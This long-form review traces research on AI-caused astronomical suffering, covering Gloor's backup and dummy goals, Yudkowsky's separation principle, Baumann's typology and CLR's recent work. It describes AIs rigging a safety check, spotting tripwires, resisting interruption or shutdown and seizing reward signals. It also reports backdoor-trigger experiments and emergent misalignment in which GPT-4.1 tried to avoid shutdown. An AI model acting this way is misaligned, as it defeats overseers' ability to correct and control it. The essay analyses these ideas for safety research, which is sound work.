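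Preventing astronomical suffering is in one sense obviously easier than achieving utopia, because an AI that does nothing causes no suffering. This is less obvious for a powerful AI that does useful work, since its safeguards have to block every route to such suffering. Suppose the AI could cause astronomical suffering in five independent ways, and a safeguard against each one works 80 percent of the time. The chance that all five safeguards work is then only about 33 percent. But partial success is worth more in preventing suffering than in pursuing utopia. Blocking four of five equally dangerous routes removes most of the expected suffering, whereas getting three of the four steps to utopia right may produce a near miss.

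*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, a post that develops Gloor's ideas, adds another point in his favour. When a rule blocks an AI's preferred plan, the AI will look for the nearest plan that the rule allows. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to give the AI good values, because the new plan is probably no closer to what they want. But if the rule forbids workers that feel pain, the AI may switch to machines that feel nothing, and a fail-safe measure needs no more than that. (It may also switch to workers whose distress the rule's wording doesn't cover.)

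Still, an outcome that is easy to avoid can be hard to make less likely. If 15 percent of uncontrolled AIs would cause astronomical suffering, 85 percent would already avoid it, but years of research might only reduce the 15 percent to 14. We can't infer from Gloor's comparison how much research would lower that percentage. His observation that hardly anyone was working on the problem is a better reason to expect early research to achieve something.

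### How much control a safeguard needs

A fail-safe measure works only if some control over the AI remains when the rest fails. Gloor asked only for enough control to "predictably avoid outcomes with the most suffering". One might ask why people with that much control couldn't align the AI fully.

Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, a talk he gave while working for the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested several reasons why it might still be possible to influence a misaligned AI's goals. An AI might behave well in training only so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. Wanting to make paperclips would motivate this just as well as wanting to make paperclips and harm other agents. Ordinary training therefore does little to select between the two goals, and a small intervention might be enough to make the first more likely. Some goals are also compatible, so an AI that wants paperclips could learn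 to make red ones and please someone who likes red things. Finally, an AI risks detection if it lies about everything it wants, so it might hide only some of its goals and leave the others open to training.

Stastny called these considerations "super theoretical". The argument about hidden goals also has a drawback, because if ordinary training doesn't keep the details of a goal fixed, an intervention's effect may not last either.

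The AI must also have no reason to undo the safeguard. A rule that interferes with its goal gives it a reason to rewrite its own code and remove the rule. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* therefore suggests building safeguards into the goal itself.

### Backup goals

Gloor proposed giving an AI a second, less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety criteria. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes a version by Caspar Oesterheld that combines the two in a single goal:

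U = U₁ if the check passes, and U₂ if it fails.

Since the backup goal, U₂, is already part of the AI's overall goal, the AI may have no reason to delete it. But it might have a reason to rig the check. If it could achieve 1,000 units under the main goal and 10 under the backup, it would try to make the check pass whether or not the main goal was safe. The designers could base the check on something the AI can't affect, such as a record of its goal from before anyone switched it on, but that check would miss any error that arose later.

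The check also has to detect failure even if the AI's miserable creations say they are happy. Gloor expected it would be hard to choose criteria that people with different values could accept. A stricter check would prevent more disasters but also more good futures, and people who hope for vast amounts of happiness have more to lose from a false alarm.

Sotala and Gloor warned that giving an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering would give any rival superintelligences a reason to make threats. An AI indifferent to suffering would avoid that problem, but it would also not object to using workers that suffer.

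Sotala and Gloor suggest instead that the AI could give people time to solve the problem of its goals more carefully. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* suggests a risk-averse backup, which would make the AI more willing to compromise than to fight. Any backup should give the AI little use for extra resources. An easily satisfied goal isn't enough, because Gloor's paperclip protector has a modest goal, which leaves it free to use galaxies for simulations.

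### Dummy goals for experiments

Backup goals are most likely to be useful in near misses, because the developers in those cases know about the danger and may welcome a safeguard. Gloor saw that teams that weren't worried about safety would be harder to interest, so he proposed that they use "dummy goals" in their early experiments. A dummy goal has to be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to use it to measure their progress on general intelligence. It should also lead to a decent outcome in the unlikely event that the system suddenly becomes superintelligent.

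A team could reward a system for solving puzzles in a small simulated world, but only until a fixed time. If the system escaped, it would have less reason to colonize space than one designed to solve as many puzzles as possible. The time-limited system might still seize computers to secure its remaining rewards.

*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* recommends that tests avoid modelling other minds where possible, since simulations and extortion both depend on such modelling, but notes that tests must also be complex enough to measure advanced abilities. Neither this proposal nor the use of an artificial goal suits language models very well. The models learn about minds from the human writing they train on, and companies train them largely on work that customers will pay for, so companies could no longer freely choose an artificial goal.

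### Which problems and designs to work on first

Partial progress on alignment can make a near miss more likely, so Gloor wanted researchers to start with the problems that would cause the worst near misses if left unsolved. For example, they might learn to verify that an unfamiliar mind is happy before learning how to make an AI create such minds in large numbers. He also wanted them to compare how badly different methods of specifying values could fail, such as writing out the AI's goal explicitly or having the AI work out what people would want after reflection. Solving problems in this order would reduce the risk only if researchers could recognize the most dangerous ones in advance and other developers were willing to wait.

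Gloor also suggested focusing safety work on the kinds of AI whose failures would be worst. Ordinary safety researchers have reason to abandon a design if they can't control its values, but someone who only wants to prevent the worst failures can still work on it, especially if that design is likely to produce the first superintelligence.

Suppose design A has a 60 percent chance of coming first and would cause 10 units of suffering if it escaped control, while design B has a 10 percent chance and would cause 100 units. If both are equally likely to escape, their expected suffering is proportional to 0.6 × 10 = 6 for A and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for B. A safeguard that halved the suffering would therefore prevent more expected suffering if applied to B, even though B is less likely to come first.

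In June 2016, Gloor singled out reinforcement learning. The AI company DeepMind had used it with great success in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, so Gloor thought the first superintelligence might well be a reinforcement learner at the top level. A pure reinforcement learner's goal refers to a signal it receives, not to the state of the world, so it may take control of the signal and then behave like a paperclip protector. Gloor suggested work on ways to give such systems better values and on interruptibility, which aims to let people stop a learning system without teaching it to resist.

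He also considered a future in which scientists copy whole human brains before they build other kinds of advanced AI. Later AI would then probably resemble the brain and have more human-like values, which would make near misses more likely. Today's language models have something in common with both cases, since developers train them on human writing and then shape them with reinforcement learning.

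*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* is more optimistic about AIs that are easy to satisfy. If a model only wants a high reward, its developers can remove some of its reasons to misbehave by giving it one. But the essay acknowledges that this won't work indefinitely, because such AIs would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. Easily satisfied AIs may therefore be safer than others before a takeover but, if Gloor is right, worse after one.

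Gloor added that none of this work should speed up AI development. This constrains his advice, because finding a way to control a promising but dangerous design also makes that design more attractive to build.

### Keeping the design away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) defined a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argued that an AI's design should be as different as possible from any design that could cause such an outcome, so that no simple mistake would turn one into the other.

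An AI that maximizes an exact description of human values, V, could cause great suffering if it failed, because a reversed sign would make it maximize −V, the opposite of those values, as in Tomasik's SignFlip. Anyone trying to extort the AI could also use V to work out which threat would be most effective.

Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy, W, to the AI's goal. W would rank a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it as the worst thing that could exist. If the goal's sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips, and an extorter would threaten to print them. But he thought the AI would see that nobody would make them if W didn't mention them, so it would leave W out of any successor it built, much as he expected an agent to drop a surrogate goal. The decoy might last if W instead penalized something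 harmless that happens occasionally anyway, but the penalty would have to be just large enough for the AI to make a small effort to prevent it.

He preferred an AI that performs limited tasks and never has a full description of human values. If its operators ask it to build a factory, it builds the factory and avoids any other large effect they haven't approved. It wouldn't fill a city with torture chambers or with parks, because either would be a large unapproved effect. Reversing its goal might lead it to destroy the world, but the goal wouldn't include information about which outcomes people consider worse than death.

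Yudkowsky thought it should be possible to keep AI designs well away from the worst outcomes, because those require an AI to seek out something very specific, while most simple goals would only kill everyone. He didn't expect the same approach to work for extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. For extinction, people can only try to prevent the error that turns one into the other.

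This argument is convincing for suffering that an AI pursues as a goal. It doesn't address workers and simulations, which could suffer even if the AI had no description of human values. Yudkowsky's standard of comparison also obscures this problem, because a universe full of paperclips could itself contain astronomical suffering if Tomasik is right about how a paperclip maximizer would behave.

### What the AI would have to do without

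An AI that learns everything people value also learns what they most want to avoid. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that early AIs shouldn't try to learn human values in general. His conclusion rules out some of the alignment research that Sotala and Gloor recommend.

He saw a possible compromise in which people label examples for the AI but give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". The AI would learn to avoid extinction and endless torture without learning that people consider torture worse. He acknowledged that a simple fault might still lead the AI to the full set of values.

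A comment on *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the same essay on Arbital, points out that such an AI would refuse to let a severely ill person die even if they begged for it, and would have no preference if it had to choose between extinction and something worse. If it chose at random, it would pick the worse outcome half the time. Assuming that both kinds of failure are equally bad, leaving out the ranking reduces the risk only if a sign error or similar fault is more than half as likely as such a choice. That seems plausible for an AI with limited tasks, but less so for one in charge of the world.

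According to another comment, an AI probably couldn't learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain.

Language models make this objection much stronger. Their training text describes torture, grief and damnation in detail, including which of these people fear most. To keep all of it out of a model, a developer would have to remove much of the history, medicine and fiction from the training data, which would make the model worse at recognizing suffering. So the strict version of Yudkowsky's proposal is probably infeasible for these models.

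But a model can know what people fear without having any goal that refers to it. For language models, the practical question is how much detail about the worst outcomes the training signal contains. In OpenAI's 2019 accident, raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so when the scores were reversed, the model learned to write it. If the raters had given the same lowest score to everything unacceptable, including gibberish, the model would have been less likely to favour obscenity, but it would also have learned less about which mistakes were serious.

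By contrast, *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* suggests training separate neural networks to detect actions that would cause suffering and, if necessary, shut the AI down. It mentions a system that Cambridge researchers designed to assess pain in sheep. If someone connected a good detector to the AI's goal with the wrong sign, it would guide the AI towards causing suffering. If the detector were used only to shut the AI down, reversing it would first stop harmless actions, which people should notice.

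### Tests and adoption by 2026

No AI company appears to have adopted backup goals, dummy goals or Yudkowsky's separation principle as a protection against astronomical suffering. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* called the whole approach "mostly theoretical" and warned that many of its suggestions might be infeasible. One suggestion is to offer an AI a fake opportunity to gain something through extortion or by causing suffering, and to shut it down if it accepts. A superintelligence might recognize that such a tripwire is a trap.

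The experiment in Stastny's talk is the closest thing to a test of Gloor's approach. Stastny tried to change how a language model misbehaves without removing the misbehaviour. In early trials, he trained GPT-3.5 to say "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a secret trigger appeared, then trained it to answer ordinary requests in lowercase without showing it the trigger. Afterwards, the trigger sometimes stopped working, but in other cases the model still produced the phrase, but in lowercase.

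For the main experiment, Stastny and his collaborators used three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to give useful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, but only when the trigger was present. They then trained it without the trigger to prefer refusing most, giving a useless answer next, and giving a useful answer least. A second language model judged how useful the answers were.

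Training the models only to refuse barely changed what they did when the trigger appeared. The three-way ranking made their answers to dangerous requests much less useful, although some highly harmful answers remained. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to rank a refusal in German between an English refusal and a harmful answer. This worked to some extent too, apparently because the unexpected output disrupted the trigger. When the researchers used more natural refusals, the German ranking had less effect and the original three-way ranking did better.

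The results support the idea that people can sometimes influence a bad behaviour that they can't remove. However, the researchers had installed the behaviour themselves, and it involved neither long-term goals nor suffering. The method also made the models slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests in general, though rarely in a useful way. Stastny wanted thorough testing before any company used it, and he was unsure whether to call the work a backup plan or a small success at alignment. *Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pursues a similar idea as a defence against misuse, with models that respond to an attack with harmless nonsense.

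Other proposals concern an AI's general character. Forethought's *Project Ideas* recommends studying which traits of a misaligned AI would be easiest to influence, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* urges companies to try making their AIs averse to risk. A misaligned AI that cared equally about every extra paperclip might attempt a rebellion with a 1 percent chance of success if winning would bring it a million times as many paperclips as obeying. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a small, certain payment. Risk aversion could prevent some takeovers, but if an AI took control anyway, its caution might lead it to run even more simulations of possible threats.

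## What later research on suffering risks took from the catalogues

In 2017, Max Daniel spoke about suffering risks (s-risks) on behalf of FRI at an effective altruism conference in Boston. According to his notes, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he wanted to reach newcomers, so he began with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In the episode, Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, refuses to work as a virtual butler. An operator named Matt speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel didn't count the story as an s-risk, which would require suffering on a far larger scale. He chose it because Matt makes Greta suffer only to get her to obey.

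Daniel reduced the catalogues to three causes: accident, conflict and evil intent. His main example of an accident was a paperclip maximizer that runs sentient simulations and worker programs, as in Tomasik's and Gloor's lists. He also suggested that the first sentient AIs might be "voiceless", or unable to use written language, so that people could make huge numbers of them suffer without noticing. Today's language models write fluently about feelings whether or not they have any, which is almost the opposite problem.

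Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since both depend on technologies that AI safety researchers already discuss. This overlooks that an AI can kill everyone whether or not machines can feel. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance that an AI escapes control and kills everyone, a 50 percent chance that programs can suffer, and a 40 percent chance that such an AI would then run enough suffering programs to matter. The chance of this kind of s-risk is 4 percent, a fifth of the chance of extinction. Daniel was more convincing when he denied that he was making a version of Pascal's wager. Pascal's argument is supposed to work however improbable hell is, while Daniel accepted that nobody should work on s-risks if their probability were zero.

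He also warned against concluding that people should work on s-risks just because they are the worst risks. The choice also depends on how likely they are, how much anyone can do about them and how many people are already trying. Some work would reduce s-risks but do little to prevent extinction. His toy example was an AI that always shuts down after 1,000 years. The shutdown would prevent long-lasting suffering, but it wouldn't stop the AI from causing extinction before then. Even for s-risks, the shutdown might not be enough, since an AI could cause astronomical suffering around a single star well before the deadline.

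Daniel expected some people to find the subject too strange to fund. He replied that almost everyone had ridiculed worries about superintelligence ten years earlier, but Bill Gates had since endorsed a book that discussed mind crime. By 2022, according to the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours rated s-risks a "potential highest priority area".

### Baumann's three categories

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sorted scenarios by what causes the suffering. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way to achieve some goal causes suffering as a side effect, and those responsible either don't care or won't give up efficiency to avoid it. The goal might be production, knowledge or entertainment. An agential s-risk arises when someone causes harm on purpose, for example out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent, as when wild animals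 suffer on many planets. If humans had put the animals there, Baumann would call the risk incidental. He worried least about natural s-risks, because nobody has found life elsewhere and he saw little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering.

Baumann's categories, unlike Gloor's, don't depend on who controls an AI. An escaped AI and a careless company could both run workers that suffer, and an inexpensive painless design might lead either to stop. But the line between incidental and agential risks isn't always clear. In Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds case, an AI deliberately creates minds that turn out to be miserable. This seems incidental by Baumann's definition, since the AI doesn't want to harm them. Anthony DiGiovanni's beginner's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) adopts the three categories but lists this kind of error under agential s-risks, together with training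 errors that make an AI seek suffering. Preventing the first kind of error requires a way to tell what unfamiliar minds feel, while checking the sign of the AI's goal might prevent the second.

The following table places the early routes in Baumann's scheme.

| Early route | Baumann's category | What later work did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and subprocesses | Incidental | Merged it with research on whether AI systems can suffer |
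| Simulations | Incidental | Kept it as a standard example; Saad developed it in 2023 |
| Threats, extortion and war | Agential | Developed it into CLR's research on conflict between AIs |
| Near misses | Agential or incidental, depending on the error | Kept it; CLR's research on malicious language models overlaps with it |
| AI that cares only about humans | Incidental | Merged it into efforts to widen moral concern |
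| Punishment and private cruelty | Agential | Developed it into research on malevolent rulers and fanatics |
| A benevolent maximizer in a hurry | Incidental | Merged it with other cases where avoiding suffering costs too much |
| Wild animals on other planets | Natural, or incidental if people spread them | Kept it as a lower priority |
| Faults in an AI's basic assumptions (Gloor's "black swans") | None | Dropped it from the typology, though CLR studies something similar |
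| Sources nobody has foreseen (Tomasik's "black swans") | Unknown s-risks of all three kinds | Developed it into an argument for broad precautions |

Later writers acknowledged some of what they took from the catalogues. Daniel referred his audience to Gloor's 2016 report and credited Bostrom with the term "mind crime". DiGiovanni cited Tomasik on whether painless digital workers are feasible, and Gloor on simulations of evolution. For conflict between AIs, however, he relied mostly on Fearon and on game theory, which the catalogues hardly used.

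In other cases, the later work only resembles the catalogues. Baumann's typology includes much the same examples of simulations and wild animals as the early lists, but he doesn't name their authors there. He probably knew their work, since he thanked Gloor and Althaus for comments on a post he published two months later.

### From scenarios to risk factors

Baumann warned that even all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. He kept each one short because people tend to treat a vivid example as typical. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (February 2019), he looked for conditions that would make many different scenarios more likely or more severe. The idea comes from disaster planning. Bad government, for example, can increase the number of people an earthquake kills, though it doesn't cause the earthquake. Baumann wrote that a comment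 by Daniel had inspired the post.

He proposed four risk factors:

- advanced technology, especially for colonizing space, because it increases how much suffering is possible;
- too little effort to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, indifference or fierce competition;
- inadequate security against people or AIs that want to do harm;
- sharply divided values, which make compromise harder and conflict more likely.

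Baumann guessed that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one. If each factor multiplies the expected suffering by m, four factors are m⁴/m = m³ times as bad as one, which is more than four times as bad whenever m is above about 1.6. If each factor doubles the suffering, four are eight times as bad as one. He reasoned that a society can partly make up for one weakness if the rest of it works well. Even if few people care about suffering, a fair political compromise might still protect its victims if protecting them requires little sacrifice.

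Baumann thought that strong defences might be a bigger concern for s-risks than weapons that favour the attacker, since nobody could stop a ruler from torturing minds inside a well-defended territory. People usually fear weapons that favour the attacker, because they make a surprise attack tempting. Strong defences would also be a problem for Gloor's scenario in which everyone gets a galaxy.

He added that more compassion should reduce incidental and natural s-risks but might increase agential ones, because a compassionate agent is a better target for threats.

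Risk factors are useful for someone who doesn't know which scenario to expect, but Baumann still had to use scenarios to identify them. Disaster planners can check factors such as bad government against real earthquakes, whereas we have no record of astronomical suffering to check Baumann's factors against. His factors are also little help in designing a particular AI.

### Targeted and broad interventions

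DiGiovanni distinguishes between targeted and broad ways to reduce s-risks. A targeted intervention is meant to block one route to astronomical suffering, for example by designing AIs that bargain without making catastrophic threats. A broad one is meant to improve conditions that affect many routes, such as political polarization or how much people care about suffering. Targeted work changes fewer things, so it has fewer ways to backfire, but it can fail completely if it rests on a wrong model of the danger. Broad work depends less on a single model, but its effects are harder to predict.

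Sotala and Gloor had recommended general alignment research as a way to reduce s-risks. DiGiovanni thinks such research is unlikely to be robustly good for this purpose, partly because of the dangers from malevolent rulers and near misses. He prefers work on cooperation between AIs, which fewer people are doing.

He also explains why the field concentrates on the worst outcomes rather than on removing all suffering from typical ones. Suppose the worst future contains 1,000 units of suffering and the median future contains 10. Moving from the worst to the median prevents 990 units, while moving from the median to none prevents only 10. Even if the first change were only a fiftieth as likely to succeed, attempting it would prevent about twice as much expected suffering. This reasoning fails if nobody can influence the worst cases, or if future suffering has many small causes. DiGiovanni compares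 having many small causes to mental illness, where people who can't find one root cause may have to treat each condition separately.

### Two organisations

Most of the later work comes from two organisations, CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann co-founded with the philosopher Magnus Vinding. Baumann's 2022 book, *Avoiding the Worst*, gathers much of his earlier thinking for general readers. His typology seems to share text with the book, since the version he revised that year refers to "the previous chapter". DiGiovanni describes the Center for Reducing Suffering as working mainly on moral philosophy and political institutions, which are broad interventions, while CLR concentrates on AI.

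Volunteers did all of CLR's work in 2013, and the organisation spent only $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. It belonged to a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, until it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. A funding shortfall forced it to cut its budget in 2023. In 2025 it lost much of its leadership, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Jesse Clifton, who had written its conflict agenda, stepped down as executive director in January, and his successor on the research side, Mia Taylor, left in August. Tristan Cook stayed on as managing director.

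The Center on Long-Term Risk now describes its goal as addressing the "worst-case risks" from advanced AI. Its *About us* page lists harmful tendencies in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them as its current concerns, although its main ethical aim is still to reduce involuntary suffering. Sentient workers and simulations, which took up much of the early catalogues, are no longer among its main research subjects.

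### CLR's research in 2025 and 2026

CLR had three lines of research in 2025: the characters, or "personas", that language models adopt; safe Pareto improvements; and "strategic readiness", its term for working out when an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks. By 2026, most of its work was on the first two.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) interest in personas led it to collaborate on the original paper about emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made models behave badly in general. CLR's *Research* page lists several later experiments. In one, researchers trained models on more than a thousand harmless examples of cheating at small tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in how someone grades a poem. After this training, GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. In another, training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in music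 and architecture made it give misaligned answers to about 16 percent of test questions.

CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to write in capital letters, but all the training examples are also in Spanish. During training, the developer adds an instruction to answer in Spanish. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training does less to make Spanish the model's general habit, and when the developer removes the instruction, the model answers in English, in capitals. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, but later work found that prompts resembling the original instruction could still bring the unwanted behaviour back.

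CLR itself links this work to s-risks. It considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure because a malicious AI might want to cause suffering. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on emergent misalignment, but that doesn't mean they share this motive. Another CLR project, closer to the early worries about threats, examines whether training an AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful. CLR had not published the results when it wrote its 2025 review.

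CLR is drafting policies to propose to AI companies on safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements meant to make everyone better off. It is also developing tests for AIs that reason or behave in ways that would prevent such agreements, and has looked at why an AI might refuse one. One reason is that accepting protection against the worst outcome could tempt the other side to demand more.

A related project concerns acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate still cooperate because each can reason about what the other will do. CLR wants AIs to be "wiser" before they make such commitments, because some mistakes might be irreversible. This resembles Gloor's worry about an AI with the right values but bad basic assumptions, though CLR doesn't credit him in its review.

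### Suffering-focused AI governance

The Center for Reducing Suffering took a broader approach in 2026 with *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, which proposes a field that would study how laws, institutions and norms for AI could reduce suffering. The concerns behind it include misuse, conflict, harmful institutions and the concentration of power. Most existing policies have other aims, such as national security or economic stability, and researchers would examine whether these policies also reduce suffering and how to improve those that don't.

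For example, a government might require tests for dangerous AI behaviour because it fears cyberattacks. A researcher in the new field could ask it to require tests for extortion too. This seems a practical way for a small group to have some influence, since it adds to rules that other people already want. But the proposal also covers public health, animal welfare and present-day warfare, so rare and distant s-risks could easily get less attention than problems with clearer evidence and more immediate victims.

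### Criticisms and replies

Much of the field's literature is still self-published. DiGiovanni's reference list includes nine works by Baumann and six by Tomasik, all online essays or preprints. Many of the people involved are also connected. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page, Baumann and Daniel are now CLR trustees and Tomasik is an adviser. Jonas Vollmer, another adviser, co-founded both CLR and Macroscopic Ventures, one of its funders. Agreement between these writers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as it was with the early catalogues.

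Some of CLR's recent work has passed outside review. Its research on emergent misalignment appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and in *Nature*, and another conference accepted a paper on safe Pareto improvements. Reviewers assessed the experiments and the mathematics, but not the claim that the work makes astronomical suffering less likely, which those papers don't test. Much of CLR's research on that question remains unpublished, so outsiders can't check it.

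The field also remains very small. In 2017, Daniel knew of no effective altruist organisation other than FRI that focused explicitly on s-risks. By 2026 there were at least two, but CLR had only six researchers and four research affiliates. After the departures of 2024 and 2025, CLR cut its community work to the essentials, and it asked donors for $400,000 to help it expand in 2026. Daniel and DiGiovanni argue that a neglected problem should offer good opportunities that nobody has taken. That is plausible for specialized work on AI bargaining, but less so for reducing political polarization, where DiGiovanni acknowledges that many people with other motives already work on it.

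A more fundamental criticism is that nobody can predict how today's actions will affect suffering in the distant future, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that people may be able to influence which of several lasting conditions the world enters without foreseeing everything that follows. Suppose an s-risk has a 10 percent chance of occurring if one kind of AI takes permanent control and a 2 percent chance if another kind does. Making the second kind 5 percentage points more likely at the expense of the first lowers the overall risk by 0.05 × (10 − 2) = 0.4 percentage points. This requires knowing which AI is safer, which he admits may be very hard to work out. He also suggests leaving future people better prepared to act on what they learn, but they might use that preparation badly.

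*Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and two colleagues, makes the problem harder for their own field. It develops the idea of "bracketing", in which people set aside consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Suppose a donation would cure 100 people now and might help or harm trillions in the far future, with no way to tell which. Under bracketing, the donor should ignore the trillions and cure the 100. The paper concludes that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the long-term future. Anyone who accepts this and still wants to work on s-risks needs a reason to think the effects of that work are more predictable than those of the donation.
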